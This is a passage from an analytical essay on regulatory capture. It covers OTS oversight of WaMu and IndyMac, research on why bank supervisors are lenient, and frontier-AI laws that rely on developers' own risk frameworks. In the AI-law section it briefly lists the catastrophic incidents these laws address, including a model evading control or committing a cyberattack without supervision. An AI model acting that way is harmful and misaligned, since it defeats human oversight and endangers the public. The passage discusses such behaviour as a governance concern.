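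Other examiners did not share this warmth. One wrote in 2007 that the office WaMu had set up to deal with regulators was "a joke" and gave them as little as it could. Another, with 24 years at the agency, recalled mostly "butting heads" with the bank's staff. James Vanasek, WaMu's chief risk officer in 2004 and 2005, thought the examiner in charge had done an excellent job of finding problems, but he could not explain why more senior officials had not acted on them.

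WaMu also lobbied the OTS over individual findings. In May 2006 it persuaded the agency to downgrade a criticism to a recommendation, and WaMu staff shared the good news by email.

WaMu did not tell the OTS about one important problem. In 2005 its own investigators found false information in 83 percent of the loans they reviewed from one California branch and 58 percent from another, and they told senior managers. The OTS learned of the investigation only after a mortgage insurer refused in 2007 to cover loans from an officer at one of the branches. WaMu finished a new report in April 2008 and at first claimed legal privilege over it. The examiner then in charge said that reading it ended his confidence in the bank's ability to police its own staff.

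### The dispute with the FDIC

The OTS could issue formal orders enforceable in court or ask for informal commitments that were not. According to the Senate subcommittee, OTS staff did not discuss enforcement action over WaMu's lending until 2008. That February, after WaMu had reported a quarterly loss of about $1 billion, the OTS lowered the bank's rating to 3 and asked its board to pass a resolution promising improvements.

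WaMu's regulatory relations officer wrote the resolution. It supported plans to sell the bank or raise capital, but did not commit WaMu to fixing the lending problems that examiners had reported for years. Two OTS managers objected, but the agency's western regional director approved it. That summer the OTS decided to ask for a stronger but still informal agreement. WaMu got the OTS to drop an outside review of how well the board oversaw the bank. The two sides signed the agreement on September 7, less than three weeks before WaMu failed.

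The FDIC had resisted Basel II because low capital could leave its insurance fund with the losses, and in 2008 it thought WaMu needed another $5 billion in capital. The estimate came from a new model of long-term losses, which the FDIC's chairman had requested after Countrywide nearly collapsed in 2007. The OTS thought the model's assumptions were faulty. WaMu met the standard for a well-capitalised bank until the day it closed.

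For years the OTS had also restricted what the FDIC could see. Under a 2002 agreement, the FDIC had to show that a bank posed a high risk before it could send extra examiners, but it needed to examine the bank to find out how risky it was. The OTS refused the FDIC's request in 2006, then granted it two months later. In 2007 the OTS let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read the home loan files.

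The FDIC had to set WaMu's deposit insurance premiums largely by these OTS ratings and the bank's capital, regardless of its own risk grade for the bank. It charged WaMu $215.7 million for 2007 and the first half of 2008, but a credit that Congress had granted to older banks cut the bill to $51 million. The FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu would cost about $41.5 billion, enough to empty the insurance fund.

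In August 2008 the FDIC formally argued for a rating of 4. An OTS official in Washington replied in September that regional staff should finish their discussions first. Both agencies issued a 4 on September 18, a week before the OTS closed the bank. The agencies' different duties explain part of the disagreement. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, observed that the OTS wanted to restore WaMu to health, while an insurer would want to settle the matter before the bank lost more of its value. But this explains the 2008 disagreement better than it explains the OTS's refusal two years earlier to let the FDIC examine the bank, when the FDIC was not disputing the rating.

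### IndyMac's $18 million

IndyMac, a California thrift that also specialised in mortgages, failed in July 2008, costing the insurance fund an estimated $10.7 billion. Two months earlier, the OTS had helped it look healthier than it was, as the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) describes.

While reviewing IndyMac's accounts for the quarter ending March 31, the accounting firm Ernst & Young proposed corrections that would have pushed the bank's capital below 10 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the minimum to count as well capitalised. On May 9, on a call with the accountants, IndyMac's chief executive asked the OTS's western regional director whether the bank could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by the end of March. The director agreed. The parent paid in $50 million that day, and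 IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to reach the threshold.

The backdating spared IndyMac from needing the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits, which are savings that brokers collect from many customers and place with banks. The law requires weaker banks to get this permission because they could otherwise use insured money to keep growing while their losses mount. Ernst & Young told the inspector general that it had accepted the backdating only because the OTS had.

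American Banker's *OTS Official Suspended for IndyMac Backdating* named the director as Darrel Dochow, who had also approved WaMu's resolution that March. The inspector general found five more thrifts that had backdated capital. In one case another senior official, in Washington, had told regional staff to have the thrift do it, even though they warned him that the necessary paperwork was missing. The OTS made only one of the five reverse the entry.

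An OTS spokesman told the International Business Times, in *U.S. bank regulators directed capital backdating*, that the money would have counted if each parent had given its thrift a written promise to pay before the quarter ended. "So, we're talking about a piece of paper in a file," he said. IndyMac's parent had about $18.3 million in cash on March 31, enough to pay. But it had made no promise, so nothing bound it to pay, and its board had intended the money for the following quarter.

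Cognitive capture is a poor explanation for this episode. Dochow would have known that a contribution made in May was not made in March, whether or not he shared IndyMac's view of the mortgage market. He may have wanted to protect a fee-paying thrift, or to avoid a panic that would cause it to fail. Managers at one of the other thrifts had warned examiners that losing well-capitalised status could cause a shortage of cash. That was a real danger, but Congress had left the decision on brokered deposits to the FDIC, whose fund would bear the loss, and the backdating kept the FDIC from making that decision.

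### AIG and the limits of a thrift supervisor

The OTS also supervised American International Group (AIG), a huge insurer, because AIG owned a small thrift. European authorities accepted the OTS as the group's supervisor under the same directive that had led investment banks to seek supervision by the SEC. AIG's financial products unit had sold credit default swaps, contracts that promised to compensate investors if certain securities lost money. About $78 billion of them covered top slices of CDOs, many of which contained subprime mortgages. If the price of those slices or AIG's own credit rating fell, AIG had to hand over cash as security. In September 2008 it could not raise enough cash, and the Fed lent it $85 billion.

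The OTS knew the swaps existed and had criticised the unit's risk management. In March 2008 it told AIG's board about weaknesses in how the company valued the swaps. But Scott Polakoff, then acting director, told the Senate a year later that the agency had focused on whether the insured securities would default and had not recognised in time how much cash AIG might need. John Reich, who ran the OTS from 2005 to 2009, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that even in September 2008 he had no idea how large AIG's liability on the swaps was.

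Like Citigroup's managers, the OTS accepted the common view that the top slices were safe. It also had little experience with derivatives, and its officials saw protecting the insured thrift as their main duty. Ignorance and a narrow mandate explain more of its conduct than a wish to please AIG does.

### What the fees explain

The OTS comes closer than most of the agencies to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Its own guidance set out the requirements for a satisfactory rating, its ratings departed from that guidance in WaMu's favour, and emails show that the bank sought particular concessions. It is harder to show that this pressure produced five years of satisfactory ratings. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* describes the Senate findings as regulatory capture. The subcommittee put more weight on a culture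 of deference, a lack of support for examiners and a focus on short-term profits. It said only that conflicts of interest may have made the OTS less willing to act.

The fee explanation is most convincing for senior officials, who had to worry about the agency's budget and future. In May 2007 Reich cancelled lunch with a colleague so that he could eat with Kerry Killinger, the chief executive of WaMu, which Reich called "my largest constituent". In July 2008 he apologised twice to Killinger for telling him about the informal agreement by email, and wrote that he would have liked to settle for a board resolution. He defended the word "constituent" as a habit from his years working in Congress. That may be true, but a constituent is someone whom a politician serves and who can take his support elsewhere, and WaMu fitted both parts of that definition. The word therefore fits both an explanation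 based on money and one based on Kwak's idea of group identity.

Other facts fit the money explanation less well. In October 2007 the OTS issued a formal order against WaMu, its largest source of fees, for failures in its controls against money laundering. It was evidently willing to confront the bank over a breach of clear legal duties, but on lending its examiners lacked firm standards and had to rely on judgement. The OCC was also funded by fees, yet Vanasek and his successor, Ronald Cathcart, who had dealt with both agencies, found the OTS much softer. Cathcart thought that the OTS believed in self-regulation. Both men had managed WaMu's risks, so they had some interest in blaming the regulator for what happened there. But examiners from the San Francisco Fed, which does not depend on banks' fees, also let findings pile up at Silicon Valley Bank.

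The OTS's leaders were probably reluctant to offend WaMu for financial reasons. This reluctance seemed harmless to them because they believed that a profitable bank with few defaults must be sound. The FDIC's examiners also believed this, although they did not have the same financial interest.

### The agency's defence and its abolition

Reich blamed WaMu's failure on a bank run, the Los Angeles Times reported in *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw a net $16.7 billion in the eight days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. JPMorgan Chase then bought the bank for $1.89 billion, and the insurance fund lost nothing. The inspectors general accepted that nobody could know whether earlier enforcement would have saved WaMu. But the bank had lost $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2008 alone, and they thought its bad loans would soon have used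 up its capital even without the run.

At a Senate hearing, Senator Tom Coburn suggested that investors would have been better off without the OTS, because they had put $7 billion into WaMu's parent in April 2008 believing that regulators had found nothing wrong. This is close to what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture. Coburn probably overstated the point, since OTS ratings were confidential and the OTS had already lowered WaMu's rating by then. But the lack of public action over WaMu's lending could easily have reassured investors.

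The Treasury proposed merging the OTS into the OCC and phasing out the thrift charter. *The Second S&L Scandal*, from the Center for Responsible Lending, supported the plan. Congress adopted only the merger. The Dodd-Frank Act required the OCC to absorb the OTS's operations by July 21, 2011 (HousingWire, *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling OTS*). The FDIC took over supervision of state-chartered thrifts, and the Fed took over supervision of thrifts' parent companies.

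The OTS's merger into the OCC stopped the two agencies from competing to supervise the same lenders. A national bank that becomes a federal thrift now keeps the OCC as its supervisor, and an insurer that owns a thrift is supervised by the Fed. The head of the OTS also lost a seat on the FDIC's board, which had given the OTS a vote on whether the FDIC could act against a thrift the OTS supervised. In 2010 the FDIC reached an agreement with the other agencies that gave it better access to large banks.

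The OCC still depends on fees from the banks it supervises, though, and those banks can still switch to a state charter. Dodd-Frank made it harder for a bank to switch while it is under an enforcement action. That rule would not have impeded WaMu during most of its riskiest lending, because the OTS took no enforcement action against it from 2003 to 2006.

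## Experiments and statistics on why supervisors go easy on banks

At the OTS, the need for fees and the belief that a profitable bank must be sound both pushed officials toward leniency, so nobody can tell from WaMu alone how much each mattered. Researchers have tried to separate such influences by studying many supervisors or many banks. Their results support group identity and local economic worries as explanations more than the hope of a job in the industry, although the only identity effect that can be quantified is small.

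### Supervisors who say "we" about the financial sector

In the Netherlands, the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, oversees the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, and the Autoriteit Financiële Markten oversees their conduct. About half of Dutch supervisors came from the industry. Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, anonymously surveyed supervisory staff at both bodies and analysed 254 responses. Both researchers worked at the central bank.

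Respondents rated six statements about the financial sector from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), including that they usually said "we" rather than "they" when talking about the sector and that criticism of it felt like a personal insult. The average score was 3.2, below the midpoint, so the typical supervisor did not identify much with the sector. Respondents averaged 4.5 on four similar statements about how strongly they identified with being a supervisor.

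The table gives the main results in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. In the first row, for example, supervisors with one standard deviation (about six years) more time in the industry scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on identification with it.

| Relationship | Effect |
|---|---|
| Years worked in the financial sector → identification with the sector | +0.18 |
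| Identification with the sector → job performance | −0.20 |
| Identification with the profession → job performance | +0.27 |
| Change in the second effect for each standard deviation of professional identification | +0.17 |

The effect of identifying with the sector depends heavily on the strength of a supervisor's professional identity. The effect is about −0.37 for supervisors whose professional identity is one standard deviation below average, and about −0.03, which is practically nothing, for those one standard deviation above.

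The effects are small. Six more years in the industry are associated with about 0.2 points more identification on the seven-point scale, and that added identification lowers performance by only two or three hundredths of a point.

The link between identification with the sector and performance is also fragile. The simple correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. The negative effect appears only when the model controls for professional identity. People who identified with the sector also tended to identify with their profession, which went with better performance and so hid the effect. The adjustment is legitimate, but it makes the result depend on the choice of statistical model.

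The performance measure is a bigger problem. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not ask managers for ratings. Instead, they asked supervisors how their boss would rate them on statements such as "adequately completes assigned duties". The answers correlated only weakly (0.17) with the formal yearly evaluations that respondents reported. Neither measures leniency, because a supervisor can complete every assigned duty and still let a bank off, and a lenient boss might even prefer that.

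In a later article, Veltrop and colleagues combined an experiment with a survey of supervisors at two Dutch agencies and found that identifying with the sector made supervisors more lenient. Industry experience made them more lenient indirectly, by strengthening this identification. As in the first study, this indirect effect was weaker among people with a strong professional identity. This is probably the most direct test of Kwak's identity mechanism on working officials. But both studies come from one small country and share a lead researcher, and an experiment cannot reproduce months of dealing with the same bankers.

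### From the laboratory to the job

Kwak's case for cultural capture rests partly on laboratory research, such as the experiments with randomly assigned groups. He also cites evidence that people conform more to others' expectations when those others are watching. The economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine compare supervisors to sports referees, who tend to favour the home team. They liken bankers to the home crowd because bankers meet supervisors every day and will be the first to object to a decision they dislike.

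Such findings may apply to trained officials too. *Bias in supervision* (Coffeng, 2022) describes an experiment in which supervisory officers were as easily swayed by the order of the evidence as undergraduates. They judged a case more harshly when they read the incriminating facts last. Experience improves judgement mainly in jobs where similar situations recur with clear cues, such as firefighting, so it probably helps supervisors more with routine inspections than with an unfamiliar trading business.

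Real inspections outside finance also provide evidence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Why Do Regulatory Firms Sometimes Underperform?* summarises a 2025 study by Sae-Seul Park, Sunkee Lee and Oliver Hahl of a private company that checks ships in port. The researchers followed 86 inspectors through 24,650 inspections of 462 vessels. The inspectors were all citizens of the country where they worked, and on average they were less rigorous with domestic clients than with foreign ones. After a major shipping accident, they were stricter with domestic clients instead. Inspectors who scored high on professionalism treated both groups alike.

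The researchers assumed that longer inspections were stricter, which may not always be true. Foreign ships might take longer to check for other reasons, such as unfamiliar paperwork, but that would not explain why the gap appeared only among the less professional inspectors, or why it reversed after the accident. The study suggests that shared identity can soften an inspection without any bribe or prior relationship. The shared identity was nationality, though, which is different from having once worked at a bank.

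Cohn and colleagues reminded employees of several banks of their profession and then gave them an investment task with real money. The reminder led them to take significantly less risk, the opposite of what we would expect if banking culture encouraged recklessness. A supervisor who thinks of herself as part of the financial sector may therefore take on some of its caution as well as its dislike of interference.

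There is less evidence on status. In their theory of identity, the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton propose that part of the reward for belonging to a group comes from its status. But Veltrop and de Haan did not ask supervisors how highly they regarded bankers, so their survey cannot show whether the supervisors who said "we" admired the industry or just felt part of it.

### State and federal examiners at the same banks

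Comparing agencies is usually difficult because banks can choose their supervisor, as Countrywide did when it moved to the OTS, and weak banks may choose lenient agencies. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by comparing the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks. Under rules that followed a 1994 act of Congress, the two take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. Since the choice of examiner is set by the schedule, any consistent difference in the ratings should come from the examiners.

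The researchers studied bank examinations from 1996 to 2010. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on a scale called CAMELS, after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, and state examiners partly reversed this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest for management, the component that leaves the most room for judgement.

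Stricter supervision is not necessarily better, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at what happened to the banks. During federal examiners' turns, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits, but their new lending did not slow. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and the FDIC sold failed banks' assets there at larger discounts. A bank whose past gap between federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider was 40 percent more likely to become a "problem bank".

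That last result is weaker than it looks, because a problem bank is one rated 4 or 5, and tough federal examiners help decide those ratings. The failures and asset sales are more objective measures. But the comparison is between states, which differ in many other ways, and the researchers accept that they have not proved that leniency caused the damage.

The researchers tested three explanations for the leniency. The best supported is concern for the local economy. When a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between state and federal ratings was about 50 percent wider. A fall of one standard deviation in house price growth widened it by about 20 percent. Some state agencies also lacked money and skilled staff, which was the second explanation. The researchers found no support for the third, corruption, in which they included the revolving door.

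In the abstract of an earlier draft of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. In the published version, they report no support for regulators' self-interest as an explanation. Researchers often change their conclusions as they improve their tests, but this change suggests that the result depends on how one measures capture.

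State regulators disliked the study. *Sumit Agarwal*, an article about the draft, reports that one of their main complaints was that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system. That is a fair reason to look closely at the data. But the article also reports that the FDIC, which employed none of the four, made 65 percent of the downgrades at the banks it shared with the states, compared with 76 percent for the Fed. Loyalty to the Fed does not explain why the FDIC was also tougher than the states.

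Leniency meant to protect local jobs does not fit the idea of capture well. A state examiner who spares a weak bank during a recession may be serving the public as he sees it, even if the delay makes the eventual failure more expensive. The bank benefits whatever his motive, and it can encourage leniency by talking about jobs and local credit. Greenspan's Fed had a similar reason for sparing subprime lenders, since it feared that rules would cut off credit to people who needed it.

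We can learn little from the study about the large banks behind the 2008 crisis. In 1996 the banks in the sample had average assets of $95 million if the state and the FDIC examined them and $160 million if the state and the Fed did, while WaMu later had more than $300 billion. The study also detects only differences between examiners, so it would miss cognitive capture that affected them all equally. If state and federal examiners had both believed that house prices could not fall nationwide, they would have given a mortgage lender the same generous rating, and their leniency would not have shown up in the results.

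### What examiners' next jobs suggest

People worry about the revolving door mainly because an examiner who hopes to work for a bank has a reason not to annoy it. PBS reported that Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the crisis, wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. Brezis and Cariolle note in *Financial Sector Regulation and the Revolving Door in US Commercial Banks* that the French call the practice *pantouflage* and the Japanese call it *amakudari*, or descent from heaven.

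Economists call it a quid pro quo when a supervisor goes easy on a bank in exchange for a future job. The rival theory, "regulatory schooling", is that banks hire former regulators for their knowledge of the rules. If so, an ambitious examiner has no reason to be lenient, because her expertise is worth more when the rules are hard to follow and strictly enforced.

If regulators earn bank jobs through leniency, more of them should leave for banks when enforcement is light, but if banks hire them for their expertise, more should leave when enforcement is heavy. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested these two theories by comparing states in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*. Their data covered more than 35,000 current and former regulators who had posted their careers on a networking website (Cochrane, 2014). All three had also worked on the study of state and federal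 examiners, so the same small group produced both of the main American results.

More people left regulation when enforcement was intense, which fits schooling better than a quid pro quo. Even more people joined at such times. The finding counts against the most familiar version of material capture, but schooling also has drawbacks. It gives regulators a career interest in complicated rules, whether or not those rules make banks safer. Complicated rules also favor large banks over small critics, who lack the money to master them.

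The test is indirect because it compares flows of people with levels of enforcement across whole states. A few examiners could still have traded favours for jobs while most of their colleagues left for ordinary reasons. A better test would check whether examiners who were lenient with a bank were more likely to be hired by it later. Career histories that people post themselves may also be incomplete, since someone who spent two years at an agency in the 1980s might not list it.

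With that caution, agencies seem to find it harder to keep people than they used to. According to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*, 88 percent of people who began working in regulation in 1988 were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who began in 2008. The share of new staff leaving each year therefore rose from about 4 percent to about 14 percent. The best educated tended to leave soonest, so the researchers warn that restrictions on later jobs could make it even harder to attract good people.

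These results suggest that supervisors' past jobs in the industry are more of a concern than their hopes of future ones. Under Kwak's identity mechanism, an examiner can be influenced by feeling that she belongs with bankers, even if she doesn't want a job at a bank. The Dutch studies trace this feeling to jobs people held before they became supervisors. Veltrop and de Haan also cite an older study of the Federal Communications Commission from 1955 to 1974, in which commissioners who had come from the industry supported its interests more throughout their time in office. Haselmann and colleagues found that the Basel negotiators who agreed most closely with large banks were those who had once worked for them.

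### How the studies fare against Carpenter's standard

None of these results proves capture by the standard that Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set out, which requires a refutable account of the public interest, a shift away from that interest, and deliberate, effective action by the industry. The studies mostly provide partial evidence of such a shift.

| Evidence | Departure from the public interest | Action by the industry |
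|---|---|---|
| First Dutch survey | Not measured, except as self-rated performance | Not studied |
| Later Dutch experiment and survey | Lenient supervision | Not studied |
| Ship inspections | Less rigorous checks on domestic clients | None needed to produce the gap |
| State and federal ratings | Softer ratings, and more failures in the softest states | No support for the revolving door as a cause |
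| Career moves | Not measured | Departures rose with enforcement, contrary to a quid pro quo |

Agarwal and colleagues come closest to meeting the first two requirements, because bank failures and lost credit can both be counted. If federal strictness had reduced lending without preventing failures, that would have cast doubt on their account of the public interest. They fall short on the third requirement, and their own explanation for state officials' leniency is that those officials cared about local jobs.

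The psychological studies could hardly meet the third requirement even with better data. When a banker becomes a supervisor and still says "we" about bankers, usually nobody sent her. Under Carpenter's standard, her leniency would count as capture only if the industry had arranged it, for example by lobbying an agency to recruit from banks. That standard is sensible for deciding whom to blame. It is less useful to an agency that wants stricter examiners, since the agency has the same problem whether or not a bank planned it.

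### Remedies and the evidence for them

A strong professional identity is the best-supported protection against capture. In the first Dutch study it almost cancelled the effect of identifying with the sector, and among ship inspectors it was associated with equal treatment. Veltrop and de Haan suggest that agencies build it through introductory programmes, further training and professional associations. They also cite a 1979 study of American utility regulators, in which commissions with larger budgets and stricter recruitment were less prone to capture. But none of this shows that training would make a supervisor stricter. People who already take the job seriously may be more likely to identify with it, in which case an agency would do better to select such people than to train everyone else.

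Simply warning supervisors about bias does not seem to work. In a survey of 201 supervisors and members of supervisory boards, Coffeng found that they thought others were more biased than themselves, and those who considered themselves most objective had the largest blind spot. She then tested messages on 138 employees of a Dutch supervisory authority. Two warnings did not change how biased they thought they were. A reassuring message, that supervisors can rely on their experience, made them less concerned about bias, so agencies could at least stop giving their staff that reassurance.

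Another proposal is the internal devil's advocate, a colleague assigned to argue against the emerging view. This seems to suit the New York Fed, where staff told David Beim that the search for consensus had weakened their findings. Coffeng tested something similar on 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations, in 47 groups of three. Each member had different information about three options, and a group could identify the best one only by pooling that information. Only a fifth of the groups chose it, which is worse than guessing. In 15 groups each member had to argue for a different option, and eight other groups had to list pros and cons. The procedures did not improve the decisions, but they left members with a stronger feeling that they had weighed the arguments well.

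The experiment was small enough to miss a moderate benefit, and the participants were not regulators. But earlier studies that Coffeng reviews also found that devil's advocates did not reliably improve decisions. In one, groups with an assigned advocate shared more information but chose no better. An agency that relied on the procedure could end up equally wrong and more confident. Someone who really disagrees may do more good than someone assigned to disagree, which was roughly Beim's argument for hiring independent thinkers.

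A public advocate would be an official, inside or outside the agency, whose permanent job is to argue for customers or taxpayers. The idea follows from Kwak's point about relationships, since an advocate could keep up the regular contact that consumer groups cannot afford. None of these experiments tests the idea, and the historical evidence from the financial agencies is mixed. Consumer groups had little influence through their seats on the Fed's advisory council. The FDIC had more success in the dispute over Basel II, where it had its own calculations and could withhold its support. An advocate with no power to delay a decision or demand data would probably have little influence, like the consumer groups on the council.

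Agencies could also recruit fewer bankers and more people with other backgrounds. This alone would probably achieve little, because in the Dutch figures years in the industry explained only a small part of how strongly people identified with it. The agency would also lose knowledge of how banks work, and an examiner without that knowledge depends more on the bank's explanations. Varied recruitment might still help by bringing in people who know different things, such as how borrowers are treated or how earlier lenders failed. But the members of Coffeng's groups also knew different things, and they mostly failed to use that knowledge.

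Veltrop and de Haan are sceptical of two more common remedies, rotating supervisors between firms and making people wait before they move between supervision and banking. They argue that identification with the sector does not fade after people leave it, and does not depend on how long they have been supervisors. In their own results, however, longer-serving supervisors identified slightly more with the sector (an effect of 0.14, statistically significant), as one would expect if regular contact with bankers had some influence. Rotation might therefore help a little, but high turnover, as on the New York Fed's Citigroup team, makes examiners more dependent on the bank.

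## AI laws that rely on developers' own definitions of risk

An examiner who relies on a bank's explanations can still check them against capital rules that the government wrote. Officials who oversee the most advanced AI have much less to check against. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act all make companies assess whether their AI models could cause a disaster. But they mostly let the companies decide when a model is dangerous and which safeguards are enough.

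### The company frameworks that came first

These rules are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Before any law required it, several had published safety frameworks, in which a developer states which AI risks it tracks, the thresholds at which it will act and what it will then do. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's framework defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI followed that December with a framework that graded models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 used "critical capability levels" in much the same way.

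GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for all three legal texts, and the wording of the texts supports this. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to cover the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, the security of unreleased models and how the company updates the document. California's legislature found that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature adopted almost the same finding.

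The EU code requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The list is close to OpenAI's from 2023. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025, three months before the code appeared. The drafters kept manipulation anyway, so they were evidently willing to depart from a leading developer's current practice.

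Some of the ideas came from outside the companies. Anthropic modelled its levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, and the nonprofit now called METR helped develop the approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments secured promises from 16 companies to publish such frameworks. Similarly, academics and officials supplied much of the theory behind Basel II, and the industry supplied working versions.

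### Who decides what

The table shows who makes the main decisions under each text. The EU column comes from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code covering the most advanced models. The New York column comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026.

| Decision | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
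| Which harms count | The code names four risks, and the developer looks for others | The statute: over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident of a listed kind | Same as SB 53 |
| When a capability is dangerous | The developer, using measurable tiers | The developer | The developer |
| Which safeguards are enough | The developer, which must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office | The developer | The developer |
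| Whether to release a model | The developer, but only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer, within its own framework | Same as SB 53 |
| Whether outsiders test the model | Required, with exceptions | The developer, which must describe its approach | Same as SB 53 |
| How fast to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |

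The American statutes define catastrophe precisely but let each developer choose how to judge whether a model could cause one. The listed incidents are a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. The developer must explain its method, but the statutes do not specify a test or a score.

The EU code requires more. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities. The developer must add a safety margin and state the conditions under which its reasons for release would no longer hold. The code is most specific about theft. Developers must protect their models against, at a minimum, insiders and a group roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. The drafters set that standard themselves, but they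 did not set one for how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

Some of the code's general terms also depend on the industry. Its glossary defines "best practice" as what the developers of these models accept as best. Many provisions require the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so developers cannot meet them just by agreeing among themselves to do little. But developers do much of the research that determines what the state of the art is.

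### Who wrote the EU code

The Commission appointed independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking to lead the drafting. The chairs for the safety chapter included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts worked for nine months and revised the text after several rounds of comments. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, took part in drafting the code as a whole. With the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters sent participants a survey due by the end of March and opened a public website to explain the text. Developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs, a channel that most other participants lacked.

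Wendy Wagner's worry about information capture applies here, because a process with so many participants favours those who have the resources to comment on every draft. But the experts wrote the drafts, and it would be hard to call them the industry's representatives.

The chairs and vice-chairs were more worried about what would happen after they finished. In the statement they published with the final chapter, they asked the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They praised the existing staff but said urgent deadlines left nobody assigned to monitor developments at the frontier. Such an office would have to learn about new dangers largely from the developers, much as the SEC's small team learned about mortgage risk from the investment banks.

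### Lobbying and expertise in California and New York

Ordinary political influence explains much of what happened in California, without any theory about how officials think. The legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose report became the basis for SB 53. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than its predecessor. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that SB 53 was weakened further after the technology industry lobbied.

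However, OpenAI opposed SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. Three advocacy organisations, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. People who wanted stricter rules therefore also accepted a law built on company frameworks, perhaps because it was the strictest they could get.

New York moved in the same direction. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have enforced that standard whatever a developer's framework said. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).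 The amendments she had negotiated replaced most of the text with California's and removed the ban. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Hochul's objection was fair, since nobody had defined an unreasonable risk, but the final text is no more specific about how much risk is too much. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

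A small group of experts has also moved between these projects and the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, advises California on carrying out SB 53. Marta Ziosi had been a vice-chair for the EU code's safety chapter. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser to the report, is at OpenAI. Another contributor has joined the California agency that receives developers' incident reports. The report discloses all these moves and notes that each person finished the work before moving. The moves show that advisers, regulators and company staff come from the same small field, which is one of the conditions under which Kwak expects people to share assumptions. They are not evidence that anyone softened a recommendation, and studies of bank regulators give little support to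 the theory that officials trade leniency for jobs.

### Legal force by December 2026

The EU code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. Developers that sign the code can show compliance by following it, and those that don't must show compliance another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. The act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

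Under the EU AI Act, a developer decides first whether its model's risks are acceptable, but the European Commission can evaluate the model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. In practice, the Commission still depends on developers' judgment because it has too few people who could make the case for overruling them.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Its main advance on voluntary promises is that a company violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework.

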